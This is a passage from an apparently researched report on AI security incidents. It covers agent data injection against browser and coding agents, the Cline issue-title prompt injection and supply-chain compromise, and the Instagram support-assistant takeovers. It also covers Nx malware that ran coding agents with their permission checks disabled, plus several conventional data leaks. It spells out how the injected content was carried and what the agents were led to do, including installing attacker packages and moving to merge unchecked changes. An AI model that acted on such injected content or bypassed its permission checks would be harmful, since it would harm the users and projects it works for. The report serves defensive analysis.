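LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

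SQL injection also relies on punctuation inserted into user input, but a database follows exact rules, so developers can prevent the attack by escaping quotation marks, which makes the database treat them as ordinary text. Escaping is not a reliable defense against this prompt injection because the model identifies structure by resemblance. The Hacker News reports that the attack worked with escaped quotation marks, curly quotation marks and even dollar signs.

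Choi and colleagues built three attacks on products that people use:

- A product review contained a fake page element with the same identifying number as a real button. Browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, could then click "Buy Now" when they meant to click "Read More".
- A comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. Coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could then run the attacker's command as the maintainer's recommended fix.
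- A proposed code change included a fake record of a check that the agent had never carried out. The agent judged the change safe and moved to merge it.

In the coding attacks, the developer still had to approve the action, but this protects less than it seems to, because the agent's explanation would be sensible if the false facts were true. The button attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

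Across six models, agent data injection succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on records in JSON, a common data format, and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages. Against some of the best defences for agents, it succeeded up to 50% of the time, while ordinary injections succeeded less than 1% of the time. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were no longer the newest when the paper appeared in July 2026, so current rates may be lower. The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data. For products that run on a vendor's servers, the researchers learned the format by jailbreaking the models, which took varying amounts of effort.

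Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid but had not told the team of any fix. There is no public report of anyone using it on a victim. The paper classifies it as a form of indirect prompt injection, which stretches the usual definition, since the model never treats the attacker's text as an instruction. Most defences against prompt injection are poorly suited to this attack because they look for hidden instructions, and it contains none.

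### What a working attack leaves unknown

A vendor-confirmed demonstration proves that every step of an attack worked together in a real product at a particular time. EchoLeak, for example, showed that a malicious email could get past a classifier, a link filter and a browser policy, which together could reasonably have been expected to stop it. But published accounts seldom include the several other facts needed to judge how much danger users were in.

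The most obvious gap in these reports is information on how reliably the attacks work. Radware reports a success rate of 100% "in repeated tests" for its final version of ShadowLeak but doesn't give the number of tests. If there were ten, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 74%. A shorter Radware advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), gives a success rate of roughly half for a simpler version. The accounts of EchoLeak and the Grok attack give no rates. Choi and colleagues are the exception, and they have published their test materials so that others can check their results.

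Even an accurate success rate would come from tests under conditions that favoured the attacker. In Radware's example, the mailbox contained an HR email with an employee's name and address, and the user asked for research on a new employee process, which was the topic of the malicious email. A real attacker would not know what was in the mailbox or when the user would next ask about it. But an attacker can easily send thousands of emails, and can therefore accept a low success rate.

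How long it takes to find such an attack is also unclear, because researchers rarely report the hours they spent. Radware describes a long series of failures, but it sent OpenAI a more reliable version only a day after its first report. It also had no special access. Anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could have connected their own mailbox, watched how the agent responded and revised the email until it worked. Lack of skill probably stops more attackers than lack of access does, and publishing an attack reduces the skill needed.

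A demonstration also can't show whether someone else found the flaw first. Microsoft could check its own systems for signs that EchoLeak had been exploited, since the stolen data would have passed through Teams. With ShadowLeak, the customer had no useful records to check, and any evidence would have been at OpenAI. "No known exploitation" is therefore stronger evidence in some rows of the table than in others. Several teams independently found variations on the same few tricks, which makes it more likely that others had found them too, but doesn't show that anyone used them.

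Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they publish. Aim Labs offers a filter for scope violations, Radware invites readers of its posts to try its product for protecting agents, and Adversa AI sells a security platform for coding agents. This gives them a reason to pick alarming examples and to claim that their attacks are the first of their kind. Radware calls ShadowLeak "impossible to prevent" in an advisory that also recommends ways to prevent it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a strong incentive to dispute the attacks but fixed them instead, so the commercial interest is a poor reason to doubt that the attacks worked. The security companies' claims about their own products deserve more doubt. Adversa AI says that its platform stopped a version of the Grok attack adapted to a coding agent, but it gives no success rate or count of false alarms.

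## Prompt injections and chatbot manipulation used by real attackers

There are few public reports of attackers using AI applications against real victims, and attackers probably used prompt injection to get in in only one of the well-known cases. In January 2026, someone put instructions for a language model into the title of a bug report to Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. Three weeks later, an unauthorised version of Cline's software appeared on its official download service. In the case with the most victims, attackers took over Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to their own email addresses.

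### The tool that sorted Cline's bug reports

People report bugs in open-source software by opening an "issue" on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated job that started Anthropic's Claude whenever anyone opened an issue, so that Claude could analyse it and respond. The job pasted the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt and gave Claude a tool for running commands.

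In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan explains how anyone with a GitHub account could have used this to take over Cline's releases. In his version of the attack, the issue's title reports an error and tells Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appears to belong to Cline but leads to code in the attacker's copy of the project. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so Claude has no chance to inspect the attacker's code first. When Khan tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude installed the package every time.

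That alone would not have achieved much, because Claude was running on a temporary machine that could not change Cline's code, and the only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub keeps a cache of files for each project, which automated jobs reuse to save time. Claude's job shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night.

A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then replace them with altered ones. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, with access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

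Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish the versions that ordinary users install. This was because the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, and npm, a large download service for JavaScript packages, ties it to the package. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs.

Most of this attack chain is conventional, and Khan had used the cache technique against other projects. Prompt injection made the first step easy. Without it, an attacker would have needed to get code accepted, compromise a maintainer or find another flaw in the automation. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) accepts that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

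### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. Nobody replied. He emailed a Cline developer on 8 January, after another researcher had raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat. On 18 January he sent the chief executive a direct message. He wrote to the security address again on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published his findings two days later, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

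Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". The delay looks worse given how quick the eventual fix was. Cline could have switched off the job in January and lost only some help with sorting issues.

Cline then made a second mistake in replacing its publishing credentials, which it started doing on 9 February. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, an extension marketplace. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all the credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

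Staff had deleted the wrong npm token. According to Rizwan, they checked the deletion on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30 and revoked the right token.

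StepSecurity, an outside company, had noticed the release much sooner, when its monitoring system flagged it after 14 minutes (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated publishing system with a cryptographic record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary account and had no such record. Cline already had a safer way of publishing but had left the old token working alongside it. Users could in principle refuse any release without the record, but Endor Labs, another security company, thinks people can realistically check this by hand only for the packages they install directly, which are a small fraction of what ends up on their machines.

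### What the altered release did

The attacker added one instruction, which made npm install OpenClaw after installing Cline. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it has broad access to the machine and runs a background service that survives a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considered the overall impact low because the installation did not set up or start that service. Plate's view seems more accurate. Likhith also points to a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected versions from before late January, and the added instruction requested the latest version.

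Cline's statement that no malicious code reached anyone is accurate in a narrow sense, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and there is no evidence that the attacker used it to access anyone's data. But the same instruction could have installed password-stealing software, and Cline had no way to stop it for eight hours. Because the actual harm was small but the security failure was severe, any single severity rating would mislead some readers.

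StepSecurity's figure of about 4,000 downloads is often restated as a stronger claim. LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, introduced the story as 4,000 "installations", although the passage it then quoted referred to downloads. A download is a request for the file. Automated build systems and security scanners make many such requests, and one machine can make several. Some machines also block the scripts that packages run during installation. But a company that keeps its own store of packages can install the software on many computers after a single download.

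The figure seems to reflect mostly Cline's normal traffic. The AI Incident Database reproduces an estimate by the security company Socket of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Nobody has published a count of affected machines. The best evidence that any were affected comes from Microsoft, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

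### Whether the injection led to the stolen token

Khan found signs of an intrusion before he published. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way that Khan's attack tool can cause. He wrote that somebody appeared to have altered the cache and that Claude's job was the most obvious way in, but that the actual route was unclear.

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, reported some of the missing details in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), after recovering a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first i, copied Cline's repository on 28 January (UTC). Twelve minutes later it opened an issue with a title containing a prompt injection much like Khan's. It closed the issue after about five minutes and changed the title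 to "user error".

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude would obey an injected title | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, and Cline's agreement that the flaw existed | Established |
| Someone sent such a title to the real repository | The issue that Bargury recovered | Established |
| Claude ran the attacker's code there | Khan's success on the copy; nobody has published the log of the real run | Inferred |
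| Someone altered the shared cache | Unusual failures in the nightly jobs over the following days | Probable |
| The npm token leaked through the altered cache | The order of events, and the anonymous email to Khan | Inferred |
| Someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation and the public npm record | Established |
| The same person did all of this | The order of events | Inferred |

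The inferences are good. The attacker used a method that had worked in every test, and the nightly jobs started failing three days later. Any other explanation requires a second, unrelated theft of the same token at about the same time. But the link is circumstantial, and Cline's post-mortem does not confirm it. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do with the flaw, then says that a third party used the token, without stating how that party got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. The Hacker News was less careful, and wrote that Khan's attack sequence was "exactly what happened". If Cline still has the record of the commands that Claude ran on 28 January, releasing it could probably settle the question.

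If Bargury is right, the attacker struck 12 days before Khan published his post, so the post did not cause the theft. But Khan's testing may have helped the attacker. He had used a public copy of the repository, where anyone could read his injected titles from 2 January, and he confirmed to Bargury that it had been public until recently. The attacker's title used the same invented package name as Khan's tests. Another company had already published the general weakness, so the attacker could have found it independently, but the shared name makes copying much more likely.

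Bargury's evidence about the attacker's motive is weaker. He concludes with "high confidence" that the account belonged to someone hunting for bug bounties, because it had tried a different technique on a test repository where New Relic, a software company, invited such attempts, and because the final payload was harmless. That is plausible, but the deceptive account name and the deleted evidence fit a criminal just as well, and elsewhere in his report he calls the person an "unknown threat actor". He also describes an attack on Cline's editor extension, although the altered release affected only the command-line program. Whatever the motive, this was exploitation in the wild, since neither Cline nor the people who installed version 2.3.0 had agreed to take part.

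### The Instagram takeovers

In March, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, promising round-the-clock help with nearly any support issue (Meta, 2026). The assistant could do account maintenance, including resetting passwords. At the end of May, hackers began sharing instructions on Telegram for using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

Krebs on Security (2026) described the method on 1 June, based on a video the hackers had posted. The attacker first used a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town. They then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link a new email address to the victim's username. The assistant sent the new address a one-time code, which the attacker could use to set a new password.

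404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* reproduced one of the requests. It is polite and a couple of lines long, with no fake system message, claim to be an administrator or instruction to ignore rules. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. The hackers defaced some of them with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of over half a million dollars, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

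Meta told the state of Maine that 20,225 people were affected. The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the attacks may have gone on for over six weeks before Meta noticed. Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message) and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some of them may have been recovering their own accounts, so Meta called its count for Nebraska an upper bound, and SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total. The newsletter This Week in Security instead reported the total as a minimum, "at least 20,225".

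Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the AI tool "worked properly". Meta blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address in a request matched the one on the account. The system sent a password reset link to an unfamiliar address when it should have rejected the address.

Meta's explanation fits the evidence better than prompt injection does, although the company has an obvious interest in protecting the reputation of its AI products and nobody outside it appears to have examined the code. The attackers did not need to divert the assistant from its job, which included linking email addresses and helping with resets. Authorisation failed because the system did not check whether the person making the request was allowed to change that account. A web form missing the same check would have let attackers take over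 the same accounts. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection.

Ian Goldin, a researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion as support staff. That is true in general, but this attack involved little persuasion. A human employee might have been suspicious of the request, and perhaps a better model would have been too, but relying on either would be poor design when ordinary software can always tell whether two email addresses match.

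Meta can fix a missing check completely, unlike a weakness to prompt injection. The company switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and said it would repair the check before relaunching. The hackers said their method failed on any account with two-factor authentication, so victims could have protected themselves by turning it on.

The chatbot may still have made matters worse. A conversational tool that handles the whole recovery process lets an attacker get through it quickly, and some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human. The number of accounts and the weeks of delay make this a major incident, whatever the technique is called.

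### Amazon Q, Nx and AIXBT

In three cases from 2025 that often appear in lists of attacks on AI, the attacker got in without fooling a model.

In July 2025, someone added unauthorised code to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon distributed it in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, so the prompt was the payload of a software supply-chain attack. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to change the project's source code. Amazon also reported that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer's systems changed. Amazon is the main source for the claim that nobody lost anything, but widespread deletion of customers' files would have been hard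 to hide.

The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, did much more damage. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx on npm. According to the Nx team, the attackers had stolen a publishing token through a flaw in the project's GitHub automation, which ran commands that an outsider had placed in the title of a proposed code change. This resembles the Cline attack, but the Nx automation passed the title to a conventional command interpreter rather than a language model.

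Once it was running on a victim's computer, the malware looked for command-line AI coding agents, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, and started them with their permission checks switched off. It asked them to search for files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what it had found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company Wiz counted more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leaked material.

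It is hard to say how much the agents added. The malware already controlled the machine and also collected GitHub and npm credentials with ordinary code, so the victims would have lost many of their credentials without the agents. An agent does give an attacker a flexible search tool that the victim has already installed and paid for, which probably helps find sensitive files in unexpected places.

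AIXBT is an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X and had control of a wallet. In March 2025, it sent 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, to an attacker. According to the project's maintainer, the attacker had broken into the dashboard used to control the agent and queued two replies that triggered the transfer. Some people initially thought the attacker had talked the agent into sending the money, but on this account the attacker had no need to deceive the model.

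Transfers of ether are public, so the loss is easy to verify. The cause is harder to verify because it depends on the maintainer's statement, and the maintainer had reasons to blame a stolen login rather than a manipulated bot. But no good public evidence shows that the bot was manipulated, so the case should not be counted as a successful prompt injection.

### Injection tools for sale

By the summer of 2026, criminals were selling one another tools for indirect prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 30 July that researchers at the security company Proofpoint had watched sellers develop, refine and advertise these tools on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also described criminals building such tools to target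 AI agents.

The advertisements are evidence of interest, and a regular subscription price suggests that the sellers at least expect customers. But they are weak evidence that the tools work, because criminals exaggerate what they sell and sometimes defraud one another, and an advertisement does not identify a victim. Proofpoint also sells protection against attacks of this kind. A buyer paying $150 a month would not need to steal much to make a profit, so if the tools work, confirmed thefts ought to follow.

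Confirmed thefts have been slow to appear. In May 2026, Willison wrote that the security disaster he expected from AI agents had still not happened. His collection of posts on prompt injection contains no case of a criminal using the technique on a confirmed victim between the Instagram takeovers and 17 September 2026. It mostly covers demonstrations, new defences and tests, along with an episode in which the attacker was an AI model under evaluation. One developer's weblog is not a complete record of crime, but Willison follows the subject closely and had predicted a disaster for 2026, so he had good reason to publicise such a case.

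| Case | Victim | Loss | Role of the model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | The agent's wallet | 55.5 ether, about $106,000 | The agent made the transfer, reportedly on commands queued through a compromised dashboard | Strong for the loss; the cause depends on the maintainer's statement |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Amazon and users of the extension | No customer losses, according to Amazon | Intended to delete files on the attacker's instructions, but the code failed to run | Strong for the tampering; Amazon is the main source on harm |
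| Nx, August 2025 | Developers who installed the altered packages | Passwords, keys and other private files | Searched infected machines for the malware | Strong, because the stolen data appeared in public repositories |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Cline and people who installed version 2.3.0 | A publishing token; unwanted software on an unknown number of machines | Probably ran the attacker's code after reading an injected issue title | Strong for the unauthorised release; circumstantial for the injection's role |
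| Instagram, April–May 2026 | Up to 20,225 users | Control of accounts, and possible access to private messages | Processed the attackers' requests, which the system failed to check | Strong for the takeovers; the technical cause depends on Meta's account |

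## Data leaks through ordinary faults and stolen credentials

Many confirmed leaks from AI products had causes as conventional as the missing check behind the Instagram takeovers, and none of these required anyone to manipulate a model. Companies have mixed up their customers' data, left databases open, published conversations that users thought were private, and lost the credentials that connect their products to other services.

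### Software faults and open systems

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the problem to its cache of account data. ChatGPT's servers fetched data from the cache over shared connections, and each connection returned answers in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and the next request received it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data had the expected format and ChatGPT displayed one customer's details to another.

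A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day caused a surge in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses, and card types, expiry dates and last four digits of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Another subscriber could have seen these details only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or by visiting a subscription page during those hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's data had been seen. It did not say how many, and it could not rule out earlier leaks. OpenAI then added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

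DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database open to the internet. In January 2025, Wiz found that anyone could query and control it without a password. Wiz found the database within minutes, according to Fortune (2025). It held over a million lines of logs, some with users' chats in plain text and others with API keys, password-like codes that let software use a service. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

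Nobody has published the number of people affected or how long the database was open. Candid.Technology reports that the log entries went back to 6 January, but DeepSeek could have opened the database later, or opened it earlier and deleted older logs. The number of people affected can't be calculated from the number of log lines either, since one user can generate many lines. There is no public report of theft, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the database was so easy to find and DeepSeek would hold the evidence of any earlier visitors.

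### Sixty-four million records and five applicants

McHire is a recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tested the site for a few hours and published their findings in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025).

They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and entered "123456" as both the username and the password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. The site numbered every applicant's chat, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the site returned a real applicant's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that person. As with Meta's support tool, the software didn't check whether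 the requester was allowed to see the record.

The 64 million figure in headlines is roughly the number of records the researchers could have reached. Paradox.ai says in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that they retrieved only seven, five of which contained personal information. McDonald's also gave the figure of five, according to Communications of the ACM.

The number of people at risk is probably well below 64 million. Carroll and Curry write of "more than 64 million applicants", but one person can apply several times, and Paradox.ai says that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million records contained personal information. Five of the seven records did, which is a higher proportion than the company's statement suggests, but seven is far too few to tell whether the statement is right.

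Paradox.ai's assurance that nobody else saw the data is harder to assess. Its records showed that nobody else had logged in to the test account since 2019. But Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to any restaurant's inbox could have used the second flaw, and the company does not explain how it ruled out access through those accounts. Paradox.ai disabled the password less than two hours after the researchers reported it and confirmed the full fix the next day.

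Krebs on Security (2025) reported another, less publicised incident at Paradox.ai, in which malware stole hundreds of passwords from a developer's personal device at the end of June. Some were for accounts belonging to other large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi, and several of those accounts shared the same seven-digit password. The malware also took a login cookie for the company's central sign-on system that was due to expire in December 2025. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords still worked. There is no evidence that anyone used them to read applicants' data, but someone had recently offered remote access to the device for sale. A criminal with working credentials would have been a more serious threat to applicants than two researchers who reported what they found.

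### Conversations that users had shared

Most chatbots have a button that copies a conversation to its own web address so the user can share it. The address is usually too long to guess, but anyone who has it can open the page. If a search engine finds the address, the conversation can appear in search results.

In summer 2025, users' conversations with ChatGPT and then Grok appeared in search results. ChatGPT users had to choose to make a conversation discoverable, and a notice warned them that it could appear in search results. Grok gave no such warning. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that the Grok pages included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted did not know that their chats were public.

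The first reports mentioned over 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, but a researcher later collected nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The larger figure is a better guide to the scale of the exposure. For Grok, the usual figure is 370,000, which Forbes (2025) took from Google's estimate of its search results. These are counts of conversations, and nobody knows how many people wrote them.

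OpenAI removed the option and asked search engines to delete the pages. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that had made accidental sharing too easy, Fortune reported. By then other sites had copies. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* gives a total for several chatbots in the same archive. The totals probably overlap, so adding them would count many conversations more than once.

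The same thing happened to Claude a year later, in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a particular Google search returned a long list of shared conversations. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic replied that users control what they share and that it does not give search engines lists of shared chats. The results soon disappeared from Google, but many pages still opened for anyone who had the link.

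Anthropic's reply is accurate but incomplete. People who send someone a link choose to show that person a conversation, and many reasonably assume that nobody else will find it. A vendor can ask search engines not to list such pages, and after the events of 2025 the risk was well known. Still, these cases are better described as accidental publication than as breaches, since nobody got past an access control. The cause was a design that users misunderstood. Grok's case is the worst because its users got no warning.

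Reports of misuse are scarce. Some marketers discussed publishing Grok chats that mentioned their products to influence search rankings, which would exploit the feature without harming the people whose chats had leaked. Anyone who found a wallet key on a public page could use it to steal from the wallet, but no victim has come forward.

### Stolen tokens from suppliers

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. They can connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another without asking for a password each time.

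According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

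The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) names several, including Cloudflare and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler. Some of the others may have lost nothing, while some may have lost data without disclosing it. Neither figure counts the people whose details were in the stolen records.

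The attackers in this case exported large volumes of data and searched it mainly for secrets such as keys for Amazon's cloud service, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). Companies often have such keys in their support records because customers paste them into messages when asking for help.

In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce because of a "security issue". Krebs on Security points out that the notice did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Google disclosed the theft six days later. A customer who read only the first notice could have reconnected Drift, which cancelled the old token, without realising that they also needed to look for stolen data and replace any passwords in it.

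In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a smaller leak at Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers. An attacker had copied a file containing some developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI said the file contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, and stopped using Mixpanel. The data could help someone write a convincing phishing email, but the attacker could not use it to log in to an account. Drift's customers suffered much more because they had given it working credentials.

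### What an AI gateway is and why attackers want its keys

A company that uses models from several vendors often routes all its requests through one program, called an AI gateway. The gateway forwards requests from employees and applications to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, records the cost and enforces limits on who can use what. It has to store an API key for each provider to forward these requests. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes LiteLLM, an open-source gateway with 97 million downloads a month.

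The security company Check Point told TechRadar that the keys give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". A thief can run expensive models and leave the victim with the bill, or sell the access to others. Security companies call this "LLMjacking". The gateway may also hold logs of requests and answers, and the computer it runs on often has credentials for the company's databases and cloud services.

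Check Point found two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway. The other let a user redirect requests, along with the provider's key, to a server of their choice. The second flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3, which seems low for a flaw that exposes the most valuable secrets in the system, although the attacker did need an account. LiteLLM has fixed both.

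Attackers have also reached the keys by tampering with LiteLLM itself. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two altered versions on PyPI, the main download service for Python packages. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the attack to Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, which the group had compromised five days earlier. LiteLLM's automated build system always ran the current version of Trivy, so it ran the altered one, which stole the token for publishing LiteLLM.

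The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys. One of the two versions ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the packages after about 45 minutes. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the attack was discovered because one of the packages crashed inside Cursor, a code editor, and that they might otherwise have stayed available longer.

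The scale of the theft became clearer in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. That is a surprisingly large number for 45 minutes. Automated systems constantly download new versions of packages, which explains some of it, but part of the data may have come from other tools that TeamPCP compromised that week. A company's domain in the archive does not prove that anyone entered its systems. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said that some of the keys still worked almost five months after the attack, although the organisations concerned had said that they had replaced them, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*, which cites TechRadar.

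### LiteLLM's second compromise

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. It was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and its Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, was available for about 50 minutes longer (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the project traced the attack to a key its team had accidentally published in May. The team marked its exposed keys for cancellation but never cancelled this one. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter one of LiteLLM's internal systems, found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had recently relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen token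 to start the release and another to approve it. Cline had similarly failed to cancel a token in February, when its staff deleted the wrong one.

The altered version had about 49,000 downloads. The Vanguard USA also repeats an estimate that the attack hit tens of thousands of users, but this has the same weakness as the download figure for Cline. Wiz has better evidence of harm. It saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, checking whether they gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the victim's users and access keys.

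### Microsoft's three intrusions

Attackers can also break into a particular company's gateway without tampering with the software's official releases. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three intrusions that Microsoft investigated. Only the first involved a gateway, which again ran LiteLLM. The other two involved RAGFlow, which searches a company's documents to help a model answer questions, and Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks.

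In the LiteLLM case, the attacker probably got in through a test feature that could run commands on the gateway's computer. Using it normally required a login, but a second flaw could bypass that in some installations. The attacker then:

1. read the gateway's settings from memory, including its master key, the providers' keys and the address and password of its database
2. downloaded a program disguised as a normal system service
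3. prepared the computer to mine cryptocurrency and removed other criminals' mining software
4. logged in to the database and copied the records of models and keys
5. added a login key of their own, so that they could come back.

After gaining access, the RAGFlow attacker altered the application to send them every new provider key as someone entered it. A company that suspected a theft and replaced its keys through the same application would therefore have given the attacker the new ones too. The alteration could survive a restart.

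In the Kestra case, the attacker probably bypassed the login page and then created a task that ran their commands. They read settings, which can include passwords, from other programs on the same machine and installed mining software.

Microsoft does not name the victims, say how long the attackers had access or report what they later did with the keys. Its monitoring recorded the commands the attackers ran, so it is more certain about what they did once inside than about how they got in. The detail of those commands makes the account credible, although Microsoft sells security products for such systems. The security company Darktrace separately reported a LiteLLM gateway mining cryptocurrency in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and decoy systems run by Wiz attracted sustained attacks on the same software.

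### Whether ordinary breaches say anything about AI

| Leak | Data exposed | Duration | Scale | Misuse found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT caching bug, March 2023 | Chat titles, contact details, partial card details | At least nine hours | Possibly 1.2% of active Plus subscribers, for payment data | None reported |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Chats, API keys, internal logs | Unknown | Over a million log lines; people unknown | None reported |
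| McHire, June 2025 | Job applicants' chats and contact details | Unknown | About 64 million records reachable; seven retrieved | None, according to Paradox.ai |
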